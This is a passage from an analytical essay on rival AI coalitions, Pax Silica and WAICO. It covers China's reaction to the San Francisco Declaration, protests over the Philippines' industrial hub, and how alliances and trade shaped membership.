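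This working group is the closest Pax Silica has come to shared AI defence. A power network in Japan and a port in Australia both need protection from AI-enabled attacks, and the group could become a place to exchange warnings or arrange access to models that find security flaws. But its published description does not commit it to either, and the group would first have to agree on the access rules that allies lacked when the June order came.

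Keeping technology secret and repairing software also call for different kinds of membership. Secrets are harder to keep with more members. If each member had an independent 2% chance per year of leaking a secret chip design, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 18% with ten members and 40% with 25. But as more members use repaired software, attackers and rogue agents have fewer places to work from. A coalition that wanted to do both would probably need a small group for its secrets and open membership for its repairs. The San Francisco Declaration may be the start of such a small group, although none of its signatories has described it that way.

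China's response was mild. On 24 November the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran a commentary titled *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A second commentary the next day, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. It predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and lose customers for the members' own companies. No Chinese retaliation against the ten signatories had come to light by early December. China ratified WAICO before the declaration, so the ratification cannot have been a response to it.

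### Protests in the Philippines

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host a large industrial hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The site would cover roughly 3,000 football fields and, by government estimates, use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Tens of thousands of people were protesting against the project by mid-November, when the ten governments met in San Francisco. Maxwell, citing the New York Times, writes that more than 70 organisations had formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and activists feared that the hub would use scarce water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

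Some of the opposition was about sovereignty. In May Joshua Bingcang, the head of the agency responsible for the site, said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Some activists also warned that the hub could become a target in a regional war, which is the fear of entrapment that Snyder describes.

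The earlier worked example treated each state as a single actor, but in the Philippines the national government may gain investment and a closer tie to the United States while people near the site lose land and water. Membership can therefore place a very large burden on some citizens even when it places little on the ministers who sign. The government had stayed in Pax Silica despite the protests, but a later one might not. A coalition that supplied only remote access to defensive AI might avoid this kind of opposition because it would need much less land, but asking members to host its data centres would make opposition more likely.

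### Who joined which group

| | Pax Silica, 25 countries in August 2026 | WAICO, 29 founders in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing alliances | The United States and 12 allies in NATO or under Pacific defence treaties; one ally of Russia (Kazakhstan) | Russia and at least four of its military allies, including Kazakhstan |
| Region | Europe 8, the Americas 7, Asia and the Pacific 6, the Middle East 3, Central Asia 1 | China, 12 other Asian states, ten African states, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela |
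| Trade | Many members trade heavily with China and need its rare earths | Many members trade heavily with China |

The regional figures for WAICO come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The two groups differ most in Africa, which has ten founders in WAICO and no members in Pax Silica. This may reflect which countries Washington and Beijing sought as members more than what African governments preferred. Washington looked for countries that could fill gaps in its supply chain, while Beijing presented its organisation as an answer to the needs of poorer countries.

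Existing alliances explain much of Pax Silica's membership. Half of the United States' 24 partners were already its allies, and several others, such as Israel and Qatar, depended on it for weapons or protection. Their signatures, like the European requests for Mythos, are therefore a weak test of Walt's theory. But France and Canada, also American allies, had not signed by August, and Bean counts Canada's absence among the common criticisms of the group.

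Trade with China is a poor guide to whether a state joined Pax Silica, the American group, or WAICO, the Chinese one. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Australia, and all three were founding members of Pax Silica. Chile and Brazil both sell more to China than to any other country, yet Chile joined Pax Silica and Brazil joined WAICO. Their politics may matter more, since Chile had a conservative president in 2026 and Brazil a left-wing one. A state that depends heavily on trade with China may join WAICO to please its main customer, or Pax Silica to find other suppliers. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) gives economic security as Japan's reason, which fits a search for other suppliers.

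States that were committed to neither side are more informative. India and the UAE belong to BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China and Russia, but they chose Pax Silica. Walt's theory would predict India's choice because India has a border dispute with China, but India also wanted the access to American technology that the Biden rule had limited. The UAE has no such dispute, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that the country works with China on AI, so its likelier motive was access to chips and models.

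Vietnam is harder for Walt to explain. It signed the WAICO agreement despite its long territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea. Malaysia and Brunei, which also have claims there, signed too. These states may think WAICO adds too little to Chinese power to be worth resisting, or that a friendly gesture might make China easier to deal with. Indonesia also chose WAICO and does not belong to Pax Silica, but Bean reports that the cargo-tracking project could later extend there. So a state outside the American group may still get some of its benefits.

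Neither list shows how much a government would give up for its side, because joining either group has required almost no sacrifice from most of them. Better evidence would be a member of Pax Silica that lost Chinese business by enforcing export controls, or a member of WAICO that turned down American chips. If Washington sends its letter, Kazakhstan may be the first state to face such a choice.
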